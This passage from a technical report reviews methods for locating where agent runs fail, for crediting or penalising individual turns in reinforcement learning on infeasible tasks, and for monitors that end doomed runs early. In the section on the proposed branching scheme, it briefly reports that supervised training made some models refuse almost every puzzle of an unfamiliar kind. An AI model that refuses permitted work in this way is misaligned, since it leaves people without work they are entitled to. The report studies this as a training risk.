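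Judges do worse at finding where a longer run first went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in software repair runs. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 chose the same step in only 21 of 57 runs. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed in 52 of the 57, but each also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

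The difference probably comes from what the judges were asked to do. The judge in HopRefusalBench was looking for evidence of a flaw the researchers already knew about, while Shen and colleagues' judges had to work out the cause themselves. A judge is therefore more likely to find the turn at which the infeasibility became evident if it is told what the obstacle was.

### Sampling continuations from each point

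Shen and colleagues also tried a method that needs no judge. For each of 47 failed runs, they restored the software to its state at a chosen step and let the agent continue from there several times. The share of continuations that succeeded was their estimate of the agent's chance of success at that step. They started with eight continuations at regular intervals and added more where the success rate fell sharply.

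They also looked for a point of no return, after which the chance of success was below 15% with 95% confidence. In practice, this meant 24 continuations without a success. The whole procedure took about 331 continuations per run.

This method finds when success became unlikely for that agent, which may be well before anyone could tell from the record. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent towards the wrong part of the program. Its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32, although nothing had visibly gone wrong. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, so no single step was responsible.

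On an infeasible task, the success rate is 0 from the start, so it never falls. Shen and colleagues say that such a task "has nothing to localize", and they say the same of any task that the agent completes at most one time in eight. Sampling therefore cannot find the turn at which the infeasibility became evident in the payment example. It also cannot distinguish an impossible task from one that is too hard for the agent.

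The team's measurements are more useful for doomed runs. When the team restarted 30 runs from scratch at the step the measurements indicated, 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued. They estimated that restarting wherever a judge had marked a mistake would have lowered the success rate.

One could adapt the method to infeasible tasks by sampling verdicts on feasibility instead of continuations. A strong model would read the record up to each turn, for both the infeasible task and its feasible twin, and judge whether the task could be done. The infeasibility would count as evident from the first turn at which the model could reliably tell the two apart. None of these teams tried this.

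In some failed runs, success never becomes impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures in customer-service tasks, where success depends on the final state of a database. After each change an agent made, they tested whether the known correct actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 runs contained a change that made this impossible. In the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable, and the team labelled the point where it gave up.

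That convention made the labels easy to guess. A rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time across the team's test sets. Researchers who test a method for locating the turn at which infeasibility became evident should compare it with a fixed guess, such as always naming the first or last turn.

### Why replaying a run is unreliable

Sampling depends on returning the agent to an earlier point, which is easy for plain text but much harder once tools have changed the environment. Zhang distinguishes three operations that people tend to treat as one. Giving the model the text of the run so far restores what it has read. Resuming its exact computation also restores its internal state. The files, databases and websites the agent has been using must be restored separately, from a saved copy, or checkpoint, of the environment.

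Suppose an agent issued a refund at turn 6, and a researcher wants to know its chances of completing the task from turn 10. Repeating the first ten turns would issue the refund twice. Giving the agent only the transcript would leave it with a record of a refund that the test database doesn't contain. Outside conditions may also have changed. If the original run failed because a service was down, and the service has since recovered, the replay would make an impossible task look feasible.

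Zhang also shows that records alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped. Suppose an agent chooses between two servers, A and B, and its choice always matches some hidden condition that is equally likely to go either way. Every recorded run succeeds, which could mean that A always works and B works only half the time, or the reverse. The records would look the same in both cases because the agent always happens to pick a working server. More records would not distinguish these cases, but restoring the same hidden condition and trying both servers would.

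Several systems save checkpoints to avoid these problems. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from faults during training, restores files and running programs together, and isolates the agent so that it can't change anything outside. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software agents, saves the files after every turn, which is enough only because it forbids programs from running in the background.

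For agents that operate screens, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the browser's memory, but does not guarantee that a restored run will behave identically if it uses outside services. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from errors, warns that even after a correct restoration, repeating the same actions can give different results if a command uses the network.

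Shen and colleagues ran their agents without network access and compared the result of every repeated command with the original, but still could not reproduce about a quarter of the runs. Their method suits software tasks in a sealed environment, while planted obstacles and judges can also be used on runs that cannot be repeated.

### What a late stop costs

Once the evident turn is known, one can put a price on stopping too early or too late. Statisticians have a standard way to do this from the theory of quickest detection, which studies how to notice a change, such as a fault in a machine, as soon as possible without raising false alarms. *Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations* (2012) traces the mathematics to Shiryaev (1963). If the change happens at turn ν and the observer raises the alarm at turn τ, the loss is

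- 1 if τ is before ν
- *c* × (τ − ν) otherwise.

The aim is to minimise the average loss, which is the probability of a false alarm plus *c* times the average delay. In the payment example ν is 4. With *c* = 0.05, stopping at turn 4 gives a loss of 0, and the agent that stops at turn 9 loses 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Stopping at turn 3 is a false alarm and gives a loss of 1, the same as stopping at turn 24. An agent with evidence at turn 7.5 that runs on to turn 80 would lose about 3.6.

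The change never occurs on a feasible task, so stopping at any turn gives a loss of 1 and finishing gives a loss of 0, however long it takes. Unlike a per-step penalty, this loss gives the agent no reason to abandon a long repair that it can finish.

The penalty depends on which moment counts as the change. If it were the moment when success became impossible, ν would be 0 in the payment example, and the penalty would be 0.15 for stopping at turn 3 and 0.45 for stopping at turn 9. The agent would lose reward for every turn it spent finding out that the task was infeasible, and would receive almost no penalty for guessing immediately.

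In the classical problem, the observer has to infer the change from noisy signals. Shiryaev proved that if the change is equally likely to arrive at each turn, the best rule is to raise the alarm once the probability that it has happened crosses a threshold, as *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) and *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2019) explain. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives another version, which minimises the delay subject to a maximum rate of false alarms. A team that can't quantify the harm of each extra turn may find this version easier to use.

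The threshold for stopping can be high. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a server it needs is permanently down, and one more turn would show whether it is. Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.1. Checking loses 0.05 if the server is down and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of 0.045, so the agent should check. With *c* = 0.05, it should stop without checking only if it is more than about 95% sure.

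The proof assumes that the observer knows how the signals behave before and after the change, which is rarely true of text from tools. Researchers have therefore trained models to supply this knowledge. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes a detector for the token at which a language model starts to make things up. It adds up the evidence from each token and raises the alarm when the total is high enough. At the same rate of false alarms, it took 11 to 13 tokens to catch an invented passage, while a simpler detector that judged each token separately took 31. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens. Both detectors missed some passages, and the delays cover only those they caught.

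Under this loss, labeling the evident turn too late penalizes a well-timed stop more than labeling it too early. Suppose the true turn is 4 and the agent stops there. The agent loses 1 if a judge places the evident turn at 6, but only 0.10 if the judge places it at 2. Anyone who uses such labels in training should therefore worry more about late labels than early ones, although a label that is much too early would also let lucky guesses escape the penalty for stopping too soon.

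## How can training give the credit to that turn?

If a trainer knows at which turn it became clear that the task could not be done, training should teach the agent to stop there and discourage whatever it did instead. Ordinary GRPO cannot do this because it gives every turn of a run the same advantage. If the run in the payment example gets a lower reward than the others in its group, GRPO makes the tool listing at turn 4 less likely along with the workarounds after it, although the listing was the most useful thing the agent did.

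### How useful tool calls get the blame

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when this discourages tool calls overall. It studies a common version of GRPO that copies a run's reward to each of its turns before computing the average. Positive and negative advantages then balance across turns, but they need not balance across the tokens that make up tool calls. The paper proves that the total credit for tool calls in a group has the same sign as

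*m*⁺ − *m*⁻,

where *m*⁺ is the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct runs and *m*⁻ is the same average in incorrect runs.

Suppose three runs of four turns succeed and one run of eight turns fails. Each turn of a successful run gets an advantage of +0.816, and each turn of the failed run gets −1.225. If the successful runs use 50 tool-call tokens per turn and the failed run uses 80, the advantages summed over all tool-call tokens are 12 × 50 × 0.816 − 8 × 80 × 1.225, or about −294. The update discourages tool calls even though three of the four runs succeeded.

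Retries make this worse. Models are more likely to call a tool again after a call has failed, and all four models in the paper's tests retried more often in runs that ended with a wrong answer. A retry that works still gets the negative advantage if the final answer is wrong. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the model's accuracy rose and then fell below that of a baseline without tools. The model kept using tools about as often, but fewer of its calls succeeded.

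The paper's remedy, TACA, adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token in a group until their average is no longer negative. It also favours tool use on questions where the runs with tools did better, and rehearses tool calls from earlier correct runs. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. But TACA adds as much to a futile workaround as to the check that exposed the obstacle, so an agent needs credit that differs from turn to turn to learn when to stop.

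### Credit for changing the expected outcome

A natural measure of a turn's credit is the value after the turn minus the value before it. The hard part is estimating those values efficiently.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did it for search agents with a frozen copy of the model from before training. After each tool call, they measured how probable this copy found the known correct answer, given the record so far. Let *d* be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus 0.1. It shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The credit for a tool call is

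δ = log( *d* before the call / *d* after the call ).

A call that halves *d* gets a reward of 0.69, one that leaves *d* unchanged gets 0, and one that doubles *d* gets −0.69. As with safe reward shaping, the total reward over a run depends only on the first and last values of *d*, so pointless calls add nothing.

A search may return only a link, and the agent sees the evidence when it opens that link. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls. Calls near the end of the run also get a share of the run's final result. Training adds a fifth of this turn credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

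On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 35.6% correctly after training with TRACE, 30.0% after GRPO and 7.2% before either. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 42.6%, 36.4% and 8.4%. With the longest look-ahead tested, though, the smaller model scored 28.9%, slightly worse than with GRPO alone.

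An infeasible task has no correct answer to score. A trainer could instead score the correct explanation, such as "no available tool can take a payment", which a pipeline like FeasiGen would already have. Listing the tools at turn 4 should then earn a large credit and the workarounds close to zero. This would reward the discovery, but the trainer would also need a penalty for each step to discourage the workarounds. Tao and colleagues tested only short, known answers, and they doubt the measure would work as well for long or open-ended outputs.

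Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value by letting the agent continue from a saved point. Their method, PROVER, uses groups in which some runs succeed but fewer than half. A judge model compares a successful run with the failed ones and picks a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The trainer restores the environment to its state just before the segment and just after it, and the agent makes eight new attempts from each point. The credit is

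Δ = success rate from after the segment − success rate from before it.

If Δ is positive, training adds it to the advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. For example, if two of eight attempts succeed when started before the segment and six of eight succeed when started after it, Δ is 0.5, and each token's advantage increases by that amount.

A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% with PROVER and 60.1% with GRPO across three environments (the household simulator ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions). GRPO with the same number of extra runs scored 59.8%, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain. The judge's choice of segment also mattered. On the search questions, Δ was positive for 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments judges chose, compared with 19.5% of random ones. PROVER increased the amount of text the agent generated in training by 2.4% to 16.8%.

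Eight attempts give a noisy estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50% both before and after a segment, the segment contributed nothing, but Δ will still be positive about 40% of the time. Training ignores negative values of Δ, so these errors can only add credit.

PROVER gives no credit in a group where every run fails, so under a success-only reward it gives none on infeasible tasks. If a correct stop counted as a success, the segment in which the agent found the obstacle could earn credit. PROVER would still not penalise the turns after that segment, because it never lowers a turn's advantage.

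### Naming the turn that went wrong

Two other methods do lower it. In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent diagnoses its own finished runs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first lists the errors in a set of runs, giving each error's type, the step where it occurred and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects any error whose quotation doesn't match. The agent then learns to write such diagnoses itself, and after every training run it reports where it went wrong. Reinforcement learning does not adjust the diagnoses directly, because the agent might then learn to report fewer errors.

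The method also has to decide how much each type of error matters. It compares successful and failed runs of the same task and estimates how strongly a higher rate of each error goes with failure. The most damaging type gets a price *w* of 1, the others get a price in proportion, and types that don't go with failure get 0. For a run of *T* steps, the formulas reduce to a simple rule as long as the total stays under a cap. Each error lowers the credit of its own step by

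λ × *w* / *T*,

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In a run of 10 steps with λ = 0.5, an error with a price of 0.4 costs its step 0.02, and one with a price of 1 costs 0.05.

These penalties differ between runs even when every run fails. In ALFWorld, all eight runs had the same outcome in about 60% of training groups. FAULT found a usable difference between runs in 95% of all groups, including every group in which all runs failed. GRPO did so in 41%. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares what different runs did from the same situation, did so in 72%, but never when all runs failed.

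Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the largest penalty falls on the right step. An independent judge model read 300 failed runs and marked the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. The team then ranked each run's steps by penalty and scored the method by the reciprocal of the marked step's rank, so a run scores 1 if that step had the largest penalty and 0.5 if it had the second largest. They allowed an error of one step and averaged the scores across runs.

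| Method | Average reciprocal rank | Largest penalty exactly on the judge's step |
|---|---|---|
| FAULT | 0.494 | 82 of 300 |
| GiGPO | 0.303 | 21 of 300 |
| Random ranking | 0.266 | not reported |

GRPO scored close to random, as expected when every step gets the same credit. GiGPO usually put its largest penalty several steps after the step the judge chose. FAULT did clearly better, but it still put its largest penalty on a different step from the judge's in almost three quarters of the runs. The judge may also be wrong, since the models in Shen and colleagues' study often disagreed about where a run first failed. The papers on TRACE and PROVER don't report a comparable measurement.

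After training with FAULT, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 91.0% of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Models that started with the same diagnosis training but then used GiGPO or GRPO completed 80.6% and 71.6%, respectively. FAULT did slightly worse than both on search questions, where runs lasted at most four steps and knowing which step went wrong helps less.

FAULT would have two problems on infeasible tasks. It learns how heavily to penalize each kind of error only from groups that contain both successes and failures, so it could not learn a penalty for an error that occurs only on infeasible tasks, such as carrying on after the evidence is complete. It also divides the penalty per error by *T*, the number of turns, so a futile turn in an 80-turn run is penalized a tenth as much as one in an 8-turn run. Zhu and colleagues divide by *T* so that short runs don't look better just for being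 short, but this makes the penalty per turn smallest in the runs that waste the most turns.

*TRIAGE* (2026) uses fixed credits instead of learned prices. A judge model reads each action with up to five turns on either side, without seeing how the run ended, and gives it one of four roles:

- **Decisive progress (+1):** the action completes part of the task, such as picking up the right object.
- **Useful exploration (+0.5):** it reveals something relevant, such as the contents of a cupboard.
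- **No progress (−0.1):** it is harmless but achieves nothing.
- **Regression (−0.5):** it does damage or repeats something without learning anything new.

Training multiplies the credit by 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the environment, and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

A 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 79.6% to 87.5% on ALFWorld and from 70.1% to 77.2% on WebShop. Most of the gain came from penalising regressions. Removing that penalty lowered the rates to 81.4% and 73.1%, while removing the exploration bonus lowered them to 85.8% and 75.5%.

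The method depends on a capable judge. The paper compared its judges with human labels for 135 actions. When the default judge reasoned before answering, its F1 score for spotting regressions in runs that later succeeded was 86%. Without reasoning, its score was 29%. Training with the non-reasoning judge produced worse agents than GRPO did. The paper does not measure how often the largest penalty falls on the decisive error.

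These roles suit the payment example quite well. Listing the tools is useful exploration, and repeating a refused action is regression, so the two would get opposite credits even if every run in the group failed. But the judge might also call a new workaround exploration if it fails in a new way, since that failure reveals something. The judge would also need an instruction to count a correct stop as decisive progress, because stopping completes no part of the task.

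### Ending the run where it failed

The methods so far leave the run as it was and change the credit for its turns. A trainer can also cut the run short, so that no later turns exist to share the credit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, did this for models that solve mathematics problems in text. At each token, ESPO computes the gap between the log-probability of the likeliest token and that of the token the model actually picked. It normalises the gap and keeps a running average, *z*, in which recent tokens count most. A second network, the critic, estimates the value *V*. The run ends when

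*z* > β × max(*V*, 0.2).

A run is therefore cut off when the model has been making unlikely choices and its prospects are poor. If its prospects are good, it can make more unlikely choices before the run is cut off. Training adjusts β so that about a quarter of runs end early.

A run that ends this way gets a reward of −1 at its last token. That token's credit is the reward minus the critic's estimate, *V*. If *V* was 0.3 just before the cut, the last token gets −1 − 0.3 = −1.3. Earlier tokens get a share of this that shrinks with distance, so the blame is concentrated near the point where the run seems to have failed.

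With a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO used 22% fewer tokens in training than standard Proximal Policy Optimization. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 46.3% on AIME 2024, from 82.9% to 85.8% on another set of competition problems and from 85.4% to 87.4% on MATH-500. On AIME, cutting runs at random points gave 42.4%, and cutting them in the right place without the −1 penalty gave 43.7%, so both the place and the penalty mattered. On average, 2.7% of runs were cut but would otherwise have reached a correct answer. If ESPO cut a quarter of runs, as intended, about one cut in nine was a mistake.

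ESPO cuts the run off from outside, so the model learns to avoid the mistake but doesn't learn to end a run itself. A negative reward would also do harm on an infeasible task. If the run ended right after the agent listed its tools, the negative reward would mostly penalize the listing. The agent should therefore get a positive reward when it chooses to stop at the turn where the task is evidently infeasible. ESPO also misses confident errors, because a model that is sure of a wrong step picks its most likely token and the gap stays small. Li and colleagues leave tool-using agents to future work.

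A similar idea comes from classic deep reinforcement learning, where agents control simulated robots and learn from a store of past experience. In *The Courage to Stop* (2025), Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that such agents waste much of their experience by playing out episodes that have already gone badly. Their method, LEAST, ends an episode at step *i* and starts a new one if

*Q*ᵢ < ωᵢ × *M*ᵢ.

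*Q*ᵢ is the total future reward that the agent expects, and *M*ᵢ is the median of that figure at the same step of recent episodes. The weight ωᵢ falls when the agent still has much to learn from its situation. If the median is 100 and the learning signal is twice its usual size, ωᵢ is 0.5 and the episode ends only when the expected reward drops below 50. (When *M*ᵢ is negative, the method divides by ωᵢ instead of multiplying.)

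LEAST improved three standard algorithms on four simulated robot tasks. In mazes with long unproductive branches, its advantage over the ordinary agent grew with the length of the maze. But its threshold is based on the median of recent episodes. If no episode can succeed, that median is low too, and the current episode doesn't look worse than usual. The method selects which experience is worth collecting, and it doesn't teach the finished agent to give up.

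### Pairs that differ in one turn

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) use examples to teach the decision itself. In one of their tasks, medical diagnosis, a model reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides after each answer whether the doctor knows enough. They looked for conversations in which a single question and answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. The right decision after that answer is to stop asking.

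They then replaced that question and answer with another, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis stayed below 30%. In the altered conversation, the right decision is to continue. The two conversations in each pair are identical up to the last exchange, so the model can tell them apart only by what the patient last said. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the explanations and decisions.

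After ordinary supervised training on single examples, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. After training on pairs, its probability of stopping rose sharply at the answers that settled the diagnosis. On a test of 102 conversations, half of them altered, the untrained model made the right decision 57% of the time. The model trained on pairs without explanations was right 85% of the time, and the one trained on pairs with explanations 66%. Liu, Qu and colleagues think the version without explanations had overfitted to conversations of this kind. On unfamiliar skin conditions, the full method did better than a rule of stopping after a fixed number of questions, while the untrained model and the one trained on single examples did worse than that rule.

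CaRT avoids the credit problem because each label applies to a single decision, so training doesn't have to trace a reward back through the run. But it teaches an agent to stop when it has enough information to answer, whereas an infeasible task requires the agent to stop when it has enough information to conclude that there is no answer.

### A branch at the evident turn

None of the papers on TACA, TRACE, PROVER, FAULT, TRIAGE, ESPO, LEAST and CaRT reports a test on infeasible tasks among its main experiments, but parts of their methods can be combined into a scheme for such tasks. The scheme below was put together for this report and is not a published method. Its numbers are only an illustration.

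In the payment example, the stop reward *s* for a correct stop is 0.3 and the step cost *c* is 0.02. The evident turn is turn 4, when the agent lists its tools. This time the agent tries workarounds from turn 5 to turn 8, and the run fails.

The run earns 0 − 8 × 0.02 = −0.16. If every run in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from GRPO.

The trainer now copies the record through turn 4 and adds a stop, in which the agent reports that it has no payment tool. CaRL also inserts refusals, but only at the end of a failed attempt. If the stop adds no turn penalty, the new branch gets a reward of 0.3 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.22. The average of this and the original branch's −0.16 is 0.03, so the stop gets an advantage of +0.19 and the workaround at turn 5 gets −0.19.

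Turns 1 to 4 appear in both branches, once with +0.19 and once with −0.19. If every token counts equally, the two cancel out, and the update comes only from what the agent did once it had the evidence. A trainer can also leave the shared turns out of the update. The trainer should not divide the advantages by their standard deviation, because with two branches that would always give +0.71 and −0.71, whatever *s* and *c* are.

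The trainer can add a stop after each later turn as well:

| Stop after turn | Reward for stopping there | Reward for carrying on to turn 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.16 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.32 |

A late stop is still much better than none, so an agent that has missed the first opportunity to stop learns to stop at the next one. But with this step penalty, stopping at turn 4 earns just 0.06 more than stopping at turn 7.

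These branches don't require restoring the environment, because stopping calls no tools. The trainer needs only the text of the run and the evident turn, which comes from a planted obstacle or a judge. PROVER, by contrast, has to return files and databases to an earlier state because the agent continues working from there.

### The feasible twin

Like any infeasible training task, each of these branches needs a feasible counterpart. In the counterpart, the agent's first three turns are identical, but the list at turn 4 includes a payment tool. The agent pays at turn 5, confirms the order at turn 6 and earns 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. A stop inserted after turn 4 gets −0.08, because stopping earns no reward when the task is feasible. Carrying on therefore scores 0.96 more than stopping.

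The twin also protects against some errors in the labels. Suppose a judge wrongly puts the evident turn at turn 3, before the agent has listed its tools. Stopping there earns 0.24 on the infeasible task, 0.40 more than carrying on, but −0.06 on the twin, 0.94 less than carrying on. The record is the same in both, so the agent can't tell which task it has, and training favours carrying on unless more than about 70% of such tasks are infeasible.

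The twin needs several runs. If the agent has the payment tool but still fails at turn 8, it earns −0.16, and the inserted stop looks better by 0.08. Averaging over several attempts from turn 4, as PROVER does, gives a fairer comparison but requires restoring the environment. If all the attempts fail, the trainer should leave the pair out.

### Credit for finding the obstacle

So far the scheme gives no credit to turn 4, where the agent lists its tools, although listing them sooner would be better. If the agent had listed them at turn 1, stopping would have earned 0.28. PROVER's comparison can supply this credit, using the average reward instead of the success rate. The trainer lets the agent continue several times from just before the listing and several times from just after it, then compares the average rewards.

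Early in training, this comparison gives turn 4 no credit, because an agent that never stops earns −0.16 from either point. Suppose it later learns to stop half the time once it has seen the list. Its average reward from after turn 4 is then 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × (−0.16) = 0.03. If only half the attempts from before turn 4 list the tools, and the rest carry on to turn 8, the average from before turn 4 is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × (−0.16) = −0.065. Turn 4 now gets a credit of about +0.095. The agent therefore has to learn to act on the evidence before training can teach it to look for the evidence early.

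The inserted stop also creates a problem for GRPO, whose formulas assume that the agent chose the actions in its runs. The trainer wrote this one, and an agent that never stops may give it a tiny probability. Training could start with supervised learning on the pairs, as in CaRT, and switch to reinforcement learning once the agent sometimes stops unprompted. Supervised training is risky too, because it led Guan and colleagues' models to refuse almost every puzzle of an unfamiliar kind. The feasible twins should reduce that risk, because half the examples would show the agent carrying on from a nearly identical record.

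## Can a predictor of failure say early enough that a run should end?

Agents judge their own chances poorly, and few teams have trained them to stop partway through a task. A team can instead leave the agent unchanged and have a separate program, a monitor, watch each run and end it when failure looks likely. The monitor applies a rule that Davidov and colleagues analysed for reasoning models, ending an attempt when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. For agents, the estimate comes from records of finished runs.

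### Learning from finished runs

An automatic test usually shows whether a finished run succeeded. The trainer can then cut the run's record at many points and label every excerpt with the final result, much as Davidov and colleagues did with finished solutions. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 61,315 such excerpts from 4,867 software repairs that GPT models attempted.

Each excerpt contains the number of steps so far and the agent's three latest actions with their results. The team labeled excerpts "abort" if the run failed and "continue" if it succeeded, except that the last two steps of a successful run were labeled "deliver". They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict these labels and used the probability of "abort", averaged over five separately trained copies, as a failure score. A check costs about $0.00024, while the large models they prompted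 for the same prediction cost 8 to 326 times as much.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, object to labelling every step of a run with its final result, because failed runs often begin with sensible steps that successful runs also contain, and identical excerpts then get opposite labels. They had a language model find the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there on as failing. In 150 runs, the model's choice was within one step of a human's 80% of the time.

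Which labels are better depends on what the monitor is for. If half the runs that open with a certain search fail, outcome labels train the monitor to give that opening a 50% chance of failure, which is correct and is what a stopping rule needs. Pan and colleagues' labels, which would mark the opening as "on track", are more useful for finding where a run went wrong.

### A threshold that did not carry over

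StopLoss checks a run every three steps from step 5 and ends it once the score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, Liang and colleagues took successful runs and noted the highest score each one reached at any check. They then set the threshold so that at most 5% of those runs would have reached it. For runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, they used 90 successful runs from other software tasks.

They tested the monitor by replaying complete runs from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software repair tasks, and the harder SWE-bench Pro. In the table, AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a failing run above a successful one when both have used similar amounts of money, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column compares the cost per solved task using the monitor with the cost when every run continues to the end.

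| Tasks and agent | AUC | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.62 | 3 of 306 (1.0%) | 6 of 119 (5.0%) | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.61 | 40 of 144 (27.8%) | 30 of 69 (43.5%) | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 9 of 107 (8.4%) | 21 of 106 (19.8%) | −30.6% |

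The target was 5% false aborts, but the actual rate was 27.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, where the monitor stopped more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, the monitor stopped no runs and only added its own cost. The AUC for GPT-5.6 Luna was almost the same on both benchmarks, so a good ranking score doesn't show that a threshold will work on new tasks.

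Part of the gap could be chance, because with only 90 runs to calibrate on, the true rate could be nearly 10% even on tasks of the same kind. The rest must come from differences between the tasks. Successful runs on Pro were longer (a median of 16 steps against 13), so they had more chances to cross the threshold at a check. The scores may also have shifted.

The warnings came early. At step 5, the AUC for GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified was already 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the same model before training. The monitor caught very few failing runs there, but when it correctly stopped one, a median of 64.5% of the run's cost was still to come. It also wrongly flagged one run to stop at step 20, when the agent was repeatedly trying to recover a stuck terminal. The monitor scored the run 0.955, above the threshold of 0.876, but the agent went on to complete the repair.

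### When stopping early pays for itself

Liang and colleagues derive a simple condition for when a monitor lowers the cost per solved task. Let *g* be the share of the agent's costs that the stops avoid, *m* the monitor's own cost as a share of the same total, and *r* the share of successful runs that it stops. Total spending changes by a factor of 1 − *g* + *m*, and the number of solved tasks by a factor of 1 − *r*. The cost per solved task therefore changes by a factor of

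(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

which is below 1 when

*g* > *m* + *r*.

The 425 GPT-5.6 Luna runs on Verified cost $28.44, and monitoring them cost $0.44, so *m* is 1.5%. The stops avoided about 7.0% of the cost and lost 1.0% of the successes. Since 7.0 is more than 1.5 + 1.0, monitoring lowered the cost per solved task. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor would have cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. Claude Opus 5 had the best AUC in the study, 0.75 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's Verified runs, and its stops avoided 16.0% of the cost. But its monitoring added 44.9% to the original cost and its stops lost 4.3% of the successes, so each solved task cost about 35% more.

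This condition values a solved task at only what it costs to produce. If a solved task is instead worth *k* times its average cost, and nobody retries the tasks that the monitor stops, the condition becomes *g* > *m* + *k* × *r*. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified, *k* must be below about 5.6. A solved task there cost 9.3 cents, so the monitor is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about 52 cents. On Pro, where the monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24%, *k* must be below about 1.6. A company that values solved tasks more highly than that would lose money on these stops, unless someone retries the stopped tasks.

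### Reading the model's internal activations

A monitor that reads a model's activations may detect a failing run sooner than one that reads only text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small models to predict, from the activations at the end of an action, whether the run would fail. They trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, using 800 finished runs for each combination of model and environment. The environments were WebShop and TextCraft, a text game in which the agent combines ingredients to make an item.

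On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.86 after one round. A classifier that saw only outward signs, such as error messages and the length of the text, was barely better than chance at that point. It became useful around round 3 or 4, by which time over a third of the runs had finished. The probes did not improve when the outward signs were added.

Ruan and colleagues then placed a check at each of the six rounds and tuned the thresholds so that 90% or 95% of successful runs would pass every check. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, compared with the best rule that checks only once.

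| Environment and model | Six checks, 90% of successes kept | One check, 90% kept | Six checks, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

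These results are much better than those of StopLoss, but the tasks are simpler and the runs last at most 20 rounds. Ruan and colleagues trained and tested the probes on tasks of the same kind. They measured savings in tokens, leaving out the computation needed to extract the activations while an agent is working.

### Why a safe check does not make a safe run

A successful run must pass every check to finish, so a guarantee for each check does not guarantee the same rate for the whole run. Suppose two checks each let through 98% of successful runs. Together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. With six such checks, the share could be anywhere from 88% to 98%, and the rates for the individual checks are not enough to narrow that range.

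Ruan and colleagues therefore tuned the checks together. They tried 46,656 combinations of strictness settings on a separate set of tasks and chose the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a share of successes two percentage points above the target. Across 24 combinations of model, environment and target, the share of successes kept on new tasks was on average within 2.4 points of the target.

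A formal guarantee needs fresh data. The team fixes the thresholds, runs the monitor on new successful runs and counts how many survive. If the true survival rate were only 99%, the chance that all *n* runs survive would be 0.99ⁿ. To promise at least 99% with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

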